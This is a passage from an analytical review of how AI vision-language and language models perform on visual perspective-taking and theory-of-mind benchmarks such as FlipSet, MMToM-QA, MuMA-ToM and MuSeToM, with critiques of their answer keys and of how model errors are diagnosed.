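The Level 2 questions in the Rotating Figure Task are about which digit or letter the person sees. The symbol always lies in front of the person and is upright from the person's position. When the person and the viewer face opposite ways, the person's 6 looks like a 9 to the viewer, as with the card on the table. When their views are neither the same nor opposite, the viewer sees the symbol more or less on its side.

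The table shows how often each model named the symbol the person saw, by the angle between the person's view and the viewer's.

| Model | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 51% | 21% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 28% | 34% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 45% | 28% | 32% | 57% |
| o3 | 60% | 37% | 33% | 72% |

GPT-4o-mini shows the clearest egocentric pattern. It reports the symbol as the viewer sees it, so it answers correctly when the two views agree but not when they are opposed.

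The two reasoning models do best near the ends of the range and worst in the middle. By contrast, adults given the original task by Surtees, Apperly and Samson answered accurately throughout but took longer the further the person was turned from their own view. Prunty and colleagues infer that the models rely on a shortcut, such as turning 6 into 9 when someone is on the opposite side, instead of rotating the scene. Similarly, an earlier study by Bridget Leonard and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting helped GPT-4o only at 180 degrees.

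A shortcut of this kind would also explain why GPT-4o did worse when it shared the person's view than when it did not. It may have turned over symbols that it should have left alone. The instructions could have encouraged this by telling the models to pay attention to whether numbers look like a 6 or a 9 from different angles.

Another possible explanation for the dip is that the model misreads which way a sideways-facing person is looking, which would be an error at an earlier step. This could account for some of o4-mini's errors, since its Level 1 accuracy dips at the same angles. It does not explain o3's dip, because o3's Level 1 accuracy is flat across angles.

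The other explanation is that a 6 lying on its side is hard to read. The controls can't rule this out, because they used only upright symbols. But the models also had to say whether the symbol was on the person's left or right, which requires no reading. The dip was smaller on that task but still present, with o4-mini's score falling from 87 per cent to 63 and then rising to 80. A weakness in transforming the view therefore seems to be part of the explanation, though probably not all of it.

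In the hardest version, two symbols lie on the floor and the model must say what the person sees on one side, so it has to work out both which symbol the question means and how it looks to them. All four models scored 75 to 80 per cent when the person's view nearly matched the viewer's. When the views were opposed, GPT-4o fell to 2 per cent, and o3 to 31 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Guessing would not produce a score as low as 2 per cent, so GPT-4o was almost certainly answering from the viewer's side.

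Newer models have similar trouble even when nobody else is in the scene. *4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) adapts a clinical test of spatial memory in which the participant studies a landscape and then picks it out from four candidates. The colours and textures always change between study and test, and in most trials the viewpoint does too. GPT-5.6 Luna identified every landscape when the viewpoint stayed the same, but only 31 per cent when it changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 65 to 39 per cent. The one person who took the test scored 100 and 82 per cent.

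Across all sixteen models, accuracy was 15 per cent for a turn of 135 degrees, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and 23 per cent for a turn of 180 degrees. Frey suggests that models may be matching a mirror image of the original picture, which partly works at 180 degrees but gives wrong answers at 135.

These models seem to retain some information about the layout. When Frey replaced the wrong candidates with landscapes that differed more from the right one, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score on the turned views rose from 39 to 85 per cent and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 31 to 55. The open models hardly improved. The best models may therefore have a rough map that lets them distinguish very different places but is too coarse for similar ones. Since the task involves no other agent, their errors can't come from a failure to consider someone else's mind. Some of the apparent egocentrism in Level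 2 tests may come from the same difficulty with spatial layout.

The newest models vary a good deal on related questions. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, an October 2026 study, includes 50 questions about three-dimensional space and tested models including Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5. On questions about which side of an object faces a given direction, one model scored below 25 per cent and another above 85. These scores are a rough guide at best, because the 50 questions are spread over many categories and each category has only a handful.

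### FlipSet: egocentric answers, and a doubtful diagnosis

*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) introduces FlipSet, a test built to separate the spatial problem from the social one. The researchers photographed a white card with a few characters on it and a toy monkey on the far side, and asked models what the monkey sees. When the card shows "81", the four options are "18", which is scored as correct, "81", which is the egocentric answer, and two others. Each of the 28 items is asked with its options in 12 different orders, which makes 336 questions per model.

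The test uses flat characters because earlier Level 2 tests, including Omni-Perspective, mostly used three-dimensional arrangements of objects. A model that fails those may not understand that others see things differently, or may be unable to work out how a complicated scene changes.

The 103 models tested had a mean accuracy of 8.96 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and the best model scored 33.9 per cent. Egocentric answers made up 75.88 per cent of all answers and about 83 per cent of the wrong ones. All the models were openly available, with 1 to 90 billion parameters, and included Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA. None belonged to the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so the results describe open models from roughly 2023 to 2025, not the leading systems of late 2026.

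Wang, Li and colleagues then gave 24 of the models two control tasks with the same pictures. Mean accuracy was 90.4 per cent on recognising that the monkey's view differs from the camera's, 26.1 per cent on mentally rotating the characters without a monkey, and 10.3 per cent on the original question, which requires both abilities. The researchers conclude that the models have both abilities but can't combine them.

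They argue that if a model recognises the difference in views with probability *t* and rotates correctly with probability *m*, it should score about *t* × *m* when it combines the two. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 100 per cent on the first control and 50.5 per cent on the second, so it should score about 50.5 per cent on the combined task, but it scored 33.9 per cent. In all, 22 of the 24 models fell short of their predicted scores.

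But multiplying in this way treats lucky guesses as ability. With four options, a model that can't rotate anything still gets 25 per cent of the rotation questions right by guessing. The average model scored barely more than that, so most of these models had very little rotation ability to combine with other abilities.

For the stronger models, one can estimate how often they really knew the answer. Suppose a model knows the rotated string for a share *k* of the items and guesses evenly on the rest. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B,

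$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.505, \quad \text{so} \quad k = 0.34.$$

If the model used this knowledge in the monkey task whenever it had it, and otherwise picked the string it sees on the card instead of guessing, it would score 34 per cent, almost exactly its actual score. For InternVL2.5-38B, the other example that Wang, Li and colleagues give, the same calculation predicts 35 per cent, and the model scored 31.

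This shows that the results don't require a failure to combine the two abilities, but it doesn't prove that the models combine them, since their wrong answers to the rotation questions may not have been guesses spread evenly across the options. Weak rotation and a strong bias towards the string in plain sight would produce much the same scores. In line with this, the models' scores on the monkey task correlated with their scores on rotation (0.75) but not with how well they recognised that the views differ (0.01).

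The 90.4 per cent also deserves some caution. Every string in the set changes when rotated. If the control question asks only whether the monkey sees something different, a model could get full marks by always answering yes.

### What would the monkey see?

FlipSet has a more basic problem. Wang, Li and colleagues describe the card as standing upright, with the camera facing the front and the monkey facing the back. From there, the monkey would see the back of the card, which is presumably blank, or a mirror image if the card were transparent. It would not see the characters rotated by 180 degrees in either case.

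A "q" painted on a window looks like a "p" from the other side of the glass. It looks like a "b" only when turned upside down. The answer key gives "b", which would be right if the card lay flat on the floor between the camera and the monkey, just as a 6 on a table looks like a 9 from the opposite side.

| On the card | Scored as correct (rotated) | Seen through a transparent card (mirrored) |
|---|---|---|
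| 81 | 18 | 18, near enough |
| q | b | p |
| d | p | b |
| nod | pou | bon |

The two readings agree for "81", the example Wang, Li and colleagues use to explain the task, which may be why the problem is easy to miss. They disagree for the longer words and for every item containing a 6 or a 9. In one sample answer, DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat gives "p" on the grounds that a "q" will look like a "p" from the opposite side. In the answer key this counts as an error, a confusion between similar shapes, although "p" is what one would see through a transparent card.

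If the description of the photographs is accurate, the 8.96 per cent measures how often models gave the rotated string, not how often they worked out the monkey's view, since the monkey would not have seen that string in most cases. The case that models fail to combine two abilities would then be weaker still, because a model that understood the scene perfectly would have no reason to apply a rotation. The close relationship between the monkey task and the rotation task would also be less surprising, since both count the rotated string as correct.

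The finding that models give egocentric answers is more robust. The string as it appears from the camera is the wrong answer whether the card is opaque, transparent or lying flat. Counting every mirror-image answer as correct would also change little, because the three non-egocentric options together received only 22.6 per cent of the answers.

The 75.88 per cent figure may still exaggerate the bias. If the card is opaque, the right answer is "nothing", which isn't one of the options. A model forced to choose might reasonably pick what is printed on the card. In another sample answer, DeepSeek-VL2 wrote that the monkey is looking at the back of the card and that the number doesn't change, and it picked "81". That is a poor answer, but the question may not have had a correct option. Photographing the same cards lying flat would settle most of these doubts.

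### Knowing what the director sees, and using it

Prunty and colleagues' second test adapts the Director Task, in which adults reached for a roll of tape that the director could not have known about. The model sees a grid of 16 compartments from the front, and the director stands behind the grid. Some compartments have opaque backs that hide their contents from him. If he asks for the smallest star and the smallest one in the grid is hidden from him, he must mean the smallest star he can see.

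When instructions referred to position from the director's point of view, such as "the topmost" or "the leftmost", o3 was right 97 per cent of the time if no hidden object fitted the description, but only 37 per cent of the time if one did. Accuracy fell from 66 to 17 per cent for o4-mini and from 45 to 13 per cent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini was right only 10 per cent of the time even when no hidden object fitted, so its accuracy could not fall much further.

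The blocked view explains only part of the drop to 37 per cent. Half of these instructions also required the model to swap left and right, because the director's left is the viewer's right. o3 could make this swap well enough when that was all it had to do, but it did worse when it also had to account for the blocked view. On the instructions that didn't require the swap, its accuracy fell from 98 to 59 per cent.

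These results combine two versions of the grid, a picture and a text table. The table lists the object in each compartment and its size, and labels the compartments with opaque backs as blocked, so the models don't need to recognise objects, judge their sizes or spot the grey panels. If the models failed only because they misread the picture, they should do well on the table.

Averaged over the four models, again without the left-right instructions, accuracy on the table fell from 95 to 42 per cent when a hidden object fitted the description. On the picture it fell from 74 to 29 per cent. Accuracy was lower with the picture in both cases, but the hidden object reduced it about as much with the table. The table is close to a given-access condition, since it specifies which compartments the director can't see into. The model still has to use that information when it interprets what he says.

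Prunty and colleagues class this as Level 2 perspective-taking because the model has to set its own view aside. Under the definitions used here, working out whether the director can see an object is Level 1, and setting one's own view aside afterwards belongs to the second step.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, measured the two abilities separately in nine newer models. In each scene, three coloured blocks stand on a table and a partition hides one of them from the director. In one version of the task, the models had to say which blocks the director could see. In a second, they had to say which block to move when he asked, for example, for the largest, and the largest block was always the hidden one. In a third, they answered the question about what he could see before choosing a block. The table gives the number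 correct out of 12 scenes.

| Model | What the director sees | Which block to move | Which block, after first saying what he sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

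Gemini 3.0 Pro made no mistakes. The other eight models correctly said what the director could see in 68 per cent of cases but chose the right block in only one of 96. Mistakes about what he could see can't explain a gap that large. When they chose wrongly, they usually picked the hidden block.

The models did not misunderstand the instruction either. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues removed the partition, the largest block in view was also the one the director meant, and all seven retested models chose it in every scene. Adding a fourth block to the original scenes made almost no difference.

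Stating first what the director could see fixed the problem completely for some models and did not help others at all. The two models whose scores stayed near zero seem to have failed for different reasons. In that version, GPT-5.4 correctly answered the question about his view in only 3 of the 12 scenes, so it usually had the wrong information to act on. Claude Opus 4.7 answered it correctly in 8 but still chose the right block in only 2.

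Twelve scenes of one type are a small basis for ranking models, and the researchers had the models choose without reasoning step by step. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so later ones may do better.

A further control suggests that some of the correct answers about the director's view may come from a shortcut. When the director stood on the same side of the table as the viewer, the partition hid nothing from him. Claude Opus 4.7 then described his view correctly in only 7 of 12 scenes, compared with all 12 when there was no partition. It seems to have treated a partition as blocking the director's view wherever he stood. That rule gives the right answer in the original scenes, where he always stood on the far side.

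## What goes wrong when both steps must be done from video or sound?

A written story states that Sally left the room and that Anne then moved the marble, but someone watching a film of the same events has to notice both. A model given the film therefore has to work out what happened before it can infer what Sally perceived or what she believes.

A failure to recover the events can go unnoticed. A model that misses the object being moved will say that Sally will look in the basket. That answer is correct if she was out of the room during the move, so on false-belief items a model that missed the move can look like one that reasons well.

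Three benchmarks test models in roughly this situation. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses videos of one simulated person searching a home. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) involves two people who may help or hinder each other. *SoMi-ToM* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) involves three characters in the video game Minecraft. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The GPT-5.4 scores come from Liao and colleagues, who tested the model on two of the three benchmarks.

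| Benchmark | What the model receives | Options | People | Strong model in the original study | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA | Video, plus text describing the home and the actions | 2 | 93.0 | 44.0 (GPT-4V) | 73.8 |
| MuMA-ToM | Video, plus dialogue or text that covers the rest | 3 | 93.5 | 56.4 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 85.4 |
| SoMi-ToM, first person | Screenshots, dialogue and game messages | 3 | 90.0 | 59.5 (GPT-4o) | not tested |
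| SoMi-ToM, third person | Subtitled video | 3 | 93.3 | 82.9 (GPT-4o) | not tested |

None of the three includes a separate question about what a character saw, so it is hard, and often impossible, to tell which step caused a wrong answer.

### MMToM-QA: what is she looking for, and where does she think it is?

MMToM-QA has 134 videos and 600 questions, half about beliefs and half about goals. In one belief question, Jennifer is about to open a cabinet. If she has been trying to get a cupcake, does she think there is one inside? The better answer is yes, because otherwise she would have little reason to open it. She can't see through the door, so the answer is still yes even though the cabinet contains only chips, a remote control and a bottle of wine.

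GPT-4V answered 94 per cent of such questions correctly when the object was in the container, and 13 per cent when it was not. It seems to have reported the contents of the cabinet instead of Jennifer's belief about them.

Misreading the video does not explain this, because GPT-4 scored 97 and 12 per cent on the same two kinds of question when it received only the text. GPT-4V, given only the video, had closer scores of 64 and 34 per cent, presumably because it often could not tell what the container held.

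Answers to belief questions alone don't show which of the two remaining explanations is correct. GPT-4V may have assumed that Jennifer knew what was in the cabinet, or it may have detected that she hadn't looked inside and still answered with the real contents.

The goal questions have the same problem. In one kind, a person opens a container, sees what is inside and closes it without taking anything, so she is probably looking for something else. GPT-4V answered 4 per cent of these questions correctly, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Jin and colleagues suspect that it treated one of the things in the container as her goal. It could have failed to detect that she had seen the contents, or failed to infer from this that she probably wanted something else.

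GPT-5.4 scored 98 per cent on the belief questions, but a very simple rule would score 100. In 200 of the questions, someone is about to open a container, and the right answer is always that she thinks the object is inside. In the other 100, she has walked past a container without checking it and has not gone back, and the right answer is that she thinks the object is not there. Inferring beliefs from actions is sensible, and people often do it, but a model can follow this rule without working out what the person saw. On the goal questions, GPT-5.4 scored 49.7 per cent, no better than guessing.

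Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, object that the video in MMToM-QA does not by itself establish whether the person saw an object such as a plate. Their own dataset, GridToM, avoids the problem by simplifying the world. Two agents move between three rooms on a grid of 70 squares, a closed door blocks all perception of what lies beyond it, and a text record lists what each agent could perceive. Every scene has a true-belief and a false-belief version. GridToM therefore omits some of the difficulties of real video, since its agents have no eyes to follow and cannot fail to notice something in plain view.

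### MuMA-ToM: a lie about some beer

In MMToM-QA, the text and the video give largely the same information. Shi and colleagues built a benchmark that divides the information between text and video, so a model must use both to know everything that happened. The text may describe the first half of an episode and the video show the second, or the video may show two people while subtitles give their conversation. The benchmark has 225 episodes and 900 questions, divided equally among what someone believes about the world, whether someone means to help or hinder, and what someone thinks another person wants.

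In one episode, John asks Mary where the beer is. "I saw it on the coffee table in the living room," she says. The video shows John going to the living room, finding the beer on the coffee table and taking it. The question asks the model to suppose that Mary was trying to hinder John, and to say where she is *least* likely to have believed the beer was: on the coffee table, in the kitchen cabinet or in the fridge. The reasoning goes like this:

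1. Mary knows that John wants the beer, because he has asked for it.
2. If she wants to hinder him, she will send him somewhere she thinks the beer is not.
3. She sent him to the coffee table.
4. So she did not think the beer was there, and the answer is the coffee table. Her plan failed because she was wrong.

This doesn't depend on what Mary saw. The only evidence of what she saw is her own remark, and if she was trying to hinder John, "I saw it" was almost certainly a lie. A model that reasons in the usual order, from her having seen the beer on the table to her believing it is there, gets the question wrong.

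The video also matters little, since the answer is the same wherever John finds the beer. It mainly adds a misleading cue by showing where the beer really is. A wrong answer could come from believing what Mary says, assuming she knows what the camera shows, failing to work out what someone who wants to hinder another person would say, or just overlooking the word "least".

Errors on other items are easier to diagnose because the wording settles one of the steps in advance. In one episode, Jessica sends Kevin to a bedroom cabinet for a magazine, and he opens and closes the cabinet without taking anything. The model must assume that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet and judge whether she is helping, hindering or indifferent. A model that uses this premise can't misjudge what she has seen or what she believes, so if it answers that she is helping, it has either missed that Kevin found nothing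 or failed to connect that with her motive. People scored 94.4 per cent on questions about such motives, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 43.9 and GPT-4o 39.6, not far above the 33 expected from guessing.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether models recognise the events in the videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro listed the actions with only 54.4 per cent accuracy. Objects are often small, or hidden by the hand that picks them up, and the model would report something like "grabs some object". Filling the gaps from the accompanying text raised accuracy to 86.6 per cent, but the text can't correct every error. Sometimes the model reports that a person took something from a fridge when she had only opened and closed it. In the magazine episode, a mistake like that would lead the model to take Jessica's lie for helpful advice.

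Shi and colleagues conclude that errors of this kind probably contribute a good deal to the low scores, but their control experiment suggests otherwise, at least for GPT-4o. It scored 50.6 per cent on the benchmark and 53.2 per cent when the researchers gave it the correct actions, so most of its errors must arise after the events are known. The control can't show whether those errors come from inferring what agents perceive or what they believe, because the list of actions doesn't include who perceived each one.

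Li, Veerabadran and colleagues (2025) found something similar with real video in *EgoToM*. They used recordings from head-mounted cameras and asked what the wearer believed at a given moment, with four options. The best models were right only a little more than half the time, whether they received video frames or human annotators' written descriptions of the action. People scored 70 per cent. This suggests that recognising events is not the whole difficulty, since the written descriptions should otherwise have closed most of that gap. However, the descriptions are an imperfect substitute for the video because they leave things out. One did not mention that the wearer was reaching for some scissors, a movement that gave away what came next.

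The answer key in EgoToM is also indirect, because GPT-4 Turbo inferred each belief from what the wearer went on to do and nobody asked the wearers what they believed. The researchers checked the questions. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) reports that models do significantly worse on such benchmarks when they have only the video, and tries to improve their performance by changing their internal activations.

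GPT-5.4, a model from 2026, scored between 82 and 90 per cent on each of the three kinds of MuMA-ToM question. The improvement since 2024 is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because Liao and colleagues measured GPT-4o at 63.6 per cent, 13 points above the figure Shi and colleagues reported for the same model. Part of the rise therefore comes from a difference in how the two groups ran the test.

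### SoMi-ToM: who has how many planks?

AI models control the characters in SoMi-ToM. Jack, Jane and John gather wood and stone to make something together, such as a boat. In 15 of the 35 tasks, Jane secretly tries to delay the others.

In 1,050 of the 1,225 questions, which are first-person, a model plays one character at some point during the task. It receives that character's screenshots, the conversation so far, the rules for making things, and the game's messages about whether the character's own actions succeeded. It must then say what materials or tools it believes one of the three characters now has. It can't see the game's messages to the other characters, so a model playing Jack has to work out John's supplies from what John says and does.

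The characters do differ in what they have access to, but the answer key makes little use of this. Fan and colleagues took the correct answers from the game's record of what each character actually held, which three experts used to label the questions. If John picks up some logs without telling anyone, Jack's belief about John's supplies is out of date, and a model that describes that belief accurately could be marked wrong. Some of the options, such as "No more than 6 oak logs", are loose enough to avoid the problem.

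GPT-4o, the best model when it reasoned step by step, scored 70.3 per cent on its own character's supplies and 54.1 per cent on the other characters'. People scored 91.9 and 89.0 per cent. The model's score was therefore about 16 points lower for the other characters than for its own, compared with about 3 points lower for people.

To find out why models failed, Fan and colleagues read the reasoning the models had written. One kind of error was failing to subtract materials that had been used. A character with 12 planks uses 4 to make a crafting table, and the model still counts 12. Another was treating a plan as its result. Jack gives the command to collect three logs but, according to the game, finds only two, and the model counts three. Models made the same mistake about other characters, counting whatever they had said they would collect as collected.

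These are mostly failures to keep track of events, which occur before the model has to consider anyone's perspective. Fan and colleagues give no counts, so it is unclear how often they happen. They suggest that a low score here reflects trouble tracking events as much as trouble understanding other minds.

The third-person questions come after the task is over. The model watches a video averaging over four minutes, with subtitles for the dialogue and the game's messages to all three characters, then says what the group was trying to make, who made the first item, or what one of the characters did. Models averaged 66.9 per cent. Some mixed up Jack and John, or mistook collecting logs for the final goal in a video that ended with a boat. The right answers don't depend on any character's limited view, so these are errors in recognising events and goals.

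### Locating someone by sound

A model can do all three of these benchmarks without audio, because the speech appears as text. Chen, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SAVVY*, built a test in which sound matters, using recordings by people going about their day in glasses fitted with a camera and seven microphones. A typical question is where the other person was, relative to the wearer, when a particular remark was made: front-left, front-right, back-left or back-right.

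People answered 93.5 per cent of these direction questions correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75.2 per cent correctly. In one recording, a guest who has been out of view for tens of seconds speaks from behind the wearer, to the right. Gemini placed him at the front-left, based on where he was last in view. Chen and colleagues point out that current models usually merge the microphones into a single channel, losing the small timing differences that reveal a sound's direction. Their system compares the signals from the microphones, combines the result with what the video shows, and answers 84.7 per cent correctly.

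So far this concerns only what the wearer can perceive. Zhou and Kong used the same recordings for the task mentioned earlier, in which a model has only the video and audio of agent A, who wears the glasses, and must predict where the other person, agent B, thinks A is.

### A test in two stages

Zhou and Kong's *Observe-to-Believe* pipeline uses a separate model for each step. In the first stage, Gemini 2.5 Pro processes A's video and records B's distance and direction, whether B is visible, and which side of B's head faces A. In the second stage, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model, receives this record, A's own movements and, in some versions, measurements from the audio. It then outputs one of the four directions.

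Between the two stages comes the field-of-view rule described earlier, written as a gate:

$$M_v = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\alpha| \le \Phi/2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here α (alpha) is the angle between the direction B is facing and the direction from B to A, and Φ (phi) is the width of B's field of view, for example 120 degrees. The gate is 1 if B can see A and 0 otherwise. The predicted belief is then

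$$\text{belief} = M_v \times F_{\text{visual}} + (1 - M_v) \times F_{\text{audio}}$$

The prediction uses only one of the two terms at a time, either what B would see or what B could hear together with how A has moved.

Guessing would give between 25 and 33 per cent, because some of the questions have three options instead of four.

| What the researchers measured | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First stage, from video alone | 59.7% |
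| First stage, from video and audio | 50.9% |
| Gemini answering the whole question directly | 34.4% |
| Full pipeline, second stage without audio | 50.7% |
| Full pipeline, second stage with audio | 50.0% |

Gemini alone did best when A and B could see each other, scoring 55.7 per cent. When neither could see the other, its score fell to 21.2 per cent, while the pipeline scored 47.7 per cent. The pipeline scored 49.1 per cent when only B could see A. A second baseline, which used questions posed from another point in the room, scored 24.4 per cent overall and 10.2 per cent when only A could see B.

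### Whose belief is it?

The "belief" in the answer key for these figures is A's true position relative to B, taken from Chen and colleagues' tracking data, which record where each person stood and which way they faced. Nobody asked B anything, so the figures do not measure what they appear to. If B heard A's voice and placed it on the wrong side, the key would still give the correct side.

B can therefore never have a false belief in this test. A program that ignored what B sees and hears and only calculated the angles would score 100 per cent. The answer key contains none of the mistakes people make when they have to locate someone without seeing them, although Zhou and Kong describe their approach as able to predict such mistakes. The test measures spatial perspective-taking, like judging whether a book is to the left of a chair.

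The instructions for the second stage also depart from the formula, because they depend on whether A can see B, while the formula's gate depends on whether B can see A. Under the instructions, if A can see B, the language model must answer with the side of B that faces A. When A is looking at B's back, B should have to rely on hearing according to the formula, but the instructions require the model to copy the visual label.

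The breakdown by who can see whom also needs some caution. One worked example is in the group where only B can see A, yet the correct answer puts A behind B and to the right. That is more than 90 degrees from the direction B is facing, well outside a 120-degree field of view. Perhaps B turned round during the clip.

Zhou and Kong call sound a "crucial lifeline" when vision fails. In the first stage, adding sound lowered accuracy by almost nine points. In the second stage, it raised accuracy by 1.4 points when only A could see B and by 0.8 points when neither could see the other, and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points when both could. These second-stage differences may well be due to chance.

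The abstract also gives a baseline of 42 per cent, which matches neither of the two baselines in the results (34.4 and 24.4). Measured against 42, the pipeline's gain would be about 9 points instead of 16. Even a 16-point gain would not show how much splitting the task helps by itself, because the pipeline also has a second model, a record of A's movements, and an explicit rule for turning B's orientation into an answer.

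### How errors pass from the first stage to the second

The experiment is more informative about how errors in the first stage affect the second. In one example, B moves around a kitchen in full view of A. In frame after frame, the first stage places A behind B to the right, when A is behind B to the left, and the second stage repeats the error. In another example, B has left the room and the first stage wrongly places A at B's front-right, but the second stage still outputs the correct answer, back-right.

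The instructions probably explain the difference. The language model has to copy the first stage's label when B is visible, so it can't correct a perceptual error. When B is hidden, it may use earlier frames and A's movements, and can sometimes detect that the label doesn't fit.

The earlier formula for combining errors in two steps gives a rough idea of how much each stage costs, with *q* as the first stage's accuracy and *r* as the chance that the second stage gives the answer that fits the first stage's label. With four options, a slip in the second stage corrects a wrong label about one time in three, so

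$$\text{accuracy} = qr + \frac{(1-q)(1-r)}{3}$$

With *q* at 0.597 and accuracy at 0.507, *r* is about 0.81. On these figures, a perfect second stage would raise the pipeline's accuracy to only 60 per cent, while a perfect first stage would raise it to 81 per cent. Most of the loss would then come from errors in working out which way B is facing.

This estimate treats every question as having four options. It also assumes that both accuracies describe the same clips and that the second stage departs from the label only at random. The example in which the second stage corrected a wrong label suggests that some departures are not random. A direct measurement would be better and not hard to make, because the tracking data already contain B's true orientation. The researchers could give the second stage that orientation instead of Gemini's estimate and count how many answers were still wrong.

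## When is what an agent perceived enough to change its belief?

A reasoner who knows exactly what an agent perceived still has to judge how far it should change the agent's belief. *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Noor, who believes that her cappuccino contains oat milk. Tasting almond in the foam gives her good reason to conclude that it is almond milk, but noticing a carton labelled "Almond Milk" nearby doesn't, however clearly she sees it, because the carton may have nothing to do with her cup.

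Sally-Anne stories rarely require this judgement, because anyone who sees the marble go into the box knows where it is. The update rule described earlier has a reasoner update an agent's belief on each event the agent perceived, but some events should change the belief more than others. Liao and colleagues make a similar distinction in their system, which checks where a piece of evidence came from and what it bears on, as well as who had access to it.

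### Ducks drawn at random, and ducks picked out

By about the age of five, children can judge whether what someone else saw was enough to change that person's belief. In *Changing minds*, Magid, Yan and colleagues (2017) showed children and a frog puppet two boxes, one with 45 rubber ducks and 15 ping-pong balls and the other with 15 ducks and 45 balls. While the frog was under the table, the experimenter covered the fronts of the boxes and switched their positions. The frog came back and watched her take three ducks in a row from the mostly-duck box in its new position. The children then had to say where the frog thought that box was.

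In one version, the experimenter drew the ducks without looking. Treating the draws as independent, three ducks in a row are

$$\frac{(3/4)^3}{(1/4)^3} = 27$$

times as likely from the duck box as from the ball box, so the frog has good reason to change his mind. In another version, she peered into the box and picked the ducks out. She could have found three ducks in either box, so the frog learns almost nothing.

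After three random draws, 63 per cent of children said the frog would now think the duck box had moved, and after five random draws 77 per cent did. When the experimenter had picked the ducks out, only 13 per cent did. With just 30 children in each group, the difference between three and five draws could be due to chance, but the difference between 63 and 13 per cent is too large for that. The children had watched the switch themselves, so the 13 per cent figure also shows that most of them were not simply naming the box's real place. These results exclude the 27 per cent of children tested who lost track of the boxes or of the frog's original belief.

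### How MuSeToM sorts its cues

Chan and colleagues built MuSeToM to test language models on the same kind of judgement. The model reads a story, the main character's initial belief, and a description of the only thing the character perceives of a later event. This is a given-access condition, so the model does not have to infer what the character perceived.

The 220 stories come from two earlier collections, 100 from BigToM and 120 from OpenToM. Three language models wrote candidate cues for six senses: sight, hearing, smell, taste, touch and proprioception (the sense of one's own position and movement). The tested model receives all the cues as text. Three human annotators discarded implausible cues and sorted the rest, which left 2,415 items.

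| Kind of cue | Items | Coffee-shop example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient: supports a definite new belief | 1,012 | The foam tastes of almond | Belief changes |
| Insufficient: bears on the belief but fits other explanations | 477 | An almond-milk carton stands nearby | No change |
| Irrelevant: does not bear on the belief | 926 | Something clatters across the room | No change |

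The three annotators had no numerical threshold for "sufficient", but they agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.74 and 0.78 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They discussed the cases they disagreed on. For 147 of the 477 insufficient cues, one annotator had at first voted that the belief should change. In one such case, a character, Paxton, thinks that Hadley doesn't like a hat. Paxton then hears Hadley, who is getting rid of the hat, say fondly that it was once a favourite. In the final label, Paxton's belief stays the same, since someone can dislike a hat they once loved.

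One of the four tasks is to determine whether the event changed the character's belief. Another is to choose her resulting belief from four options: the old belief, the new one, a different wrong belief, or uncertainty. The other two repeat these tasks with an irrelevant cue added to each sufficient or insufficient cue as a distraction.

### Models accept too much

The table gives the best score among 18 models on each task when the models answered directly. The last column gives the score for always answering "no change" on the first two tasks and "change" on the others.

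| Task | Best model | Accuracy | People | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a change | MiniMax-M2.5 | 86.05% | 94.29% | 58% |
| Name the resulting belief | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 75.40% | 93.83% | 58% |
| Detect a change, with distraction | GPT-OSS-120B | 80.51% | 90.76% | 68% |
| Name the resulting belief, with distraction | Qwen3.5-397B | 71.27% | 90.02% | 68% |

The tested models include open ones from early 2026 but no Claude or Gemini models, and the only GPT model newer than GPT-4o is the open GPT-OSS-120B. The scores therefore do not show how the leading systems of late 2026 perform.

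The last column explains why GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy at detecting a change rose from 45 to 65 per cent when Chan and colleagues added the distracting cues. GPT-3.5 Turbo reports a change in almost every item, and this causes fewer errors in the tasks with distraction because most of the main cues there are sufficient, not because the distraction helps it.

Stronger models have a milder form of the same bias. On the yes-or-no question, MiniMax-M2.5 accepted about 90 per cent of the sufficient cues but rejected only about 66 per cent of the insufficient ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 87 and 37 per cent. Chan and colleagues call this *over-updating* and report larger gaps between the two rates, of 46 points for MiniMax-M2.5 and 69 for GPT-4o. Their figures also include the multiple-choice task, where they count any answer except the old belief as a change, even "she is uncertain".

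They also compared cues in 138 groups where the story, initial belief, event and sense stayed the same and only the strength of the cue varied. On average, models judged both the sufficient and the insufficient cue correctly in 26.7 per cent of cases, about as often as coin-flipping would. They judged both the sufficient and the irrelevant cue correctly in 47.4 per cent.

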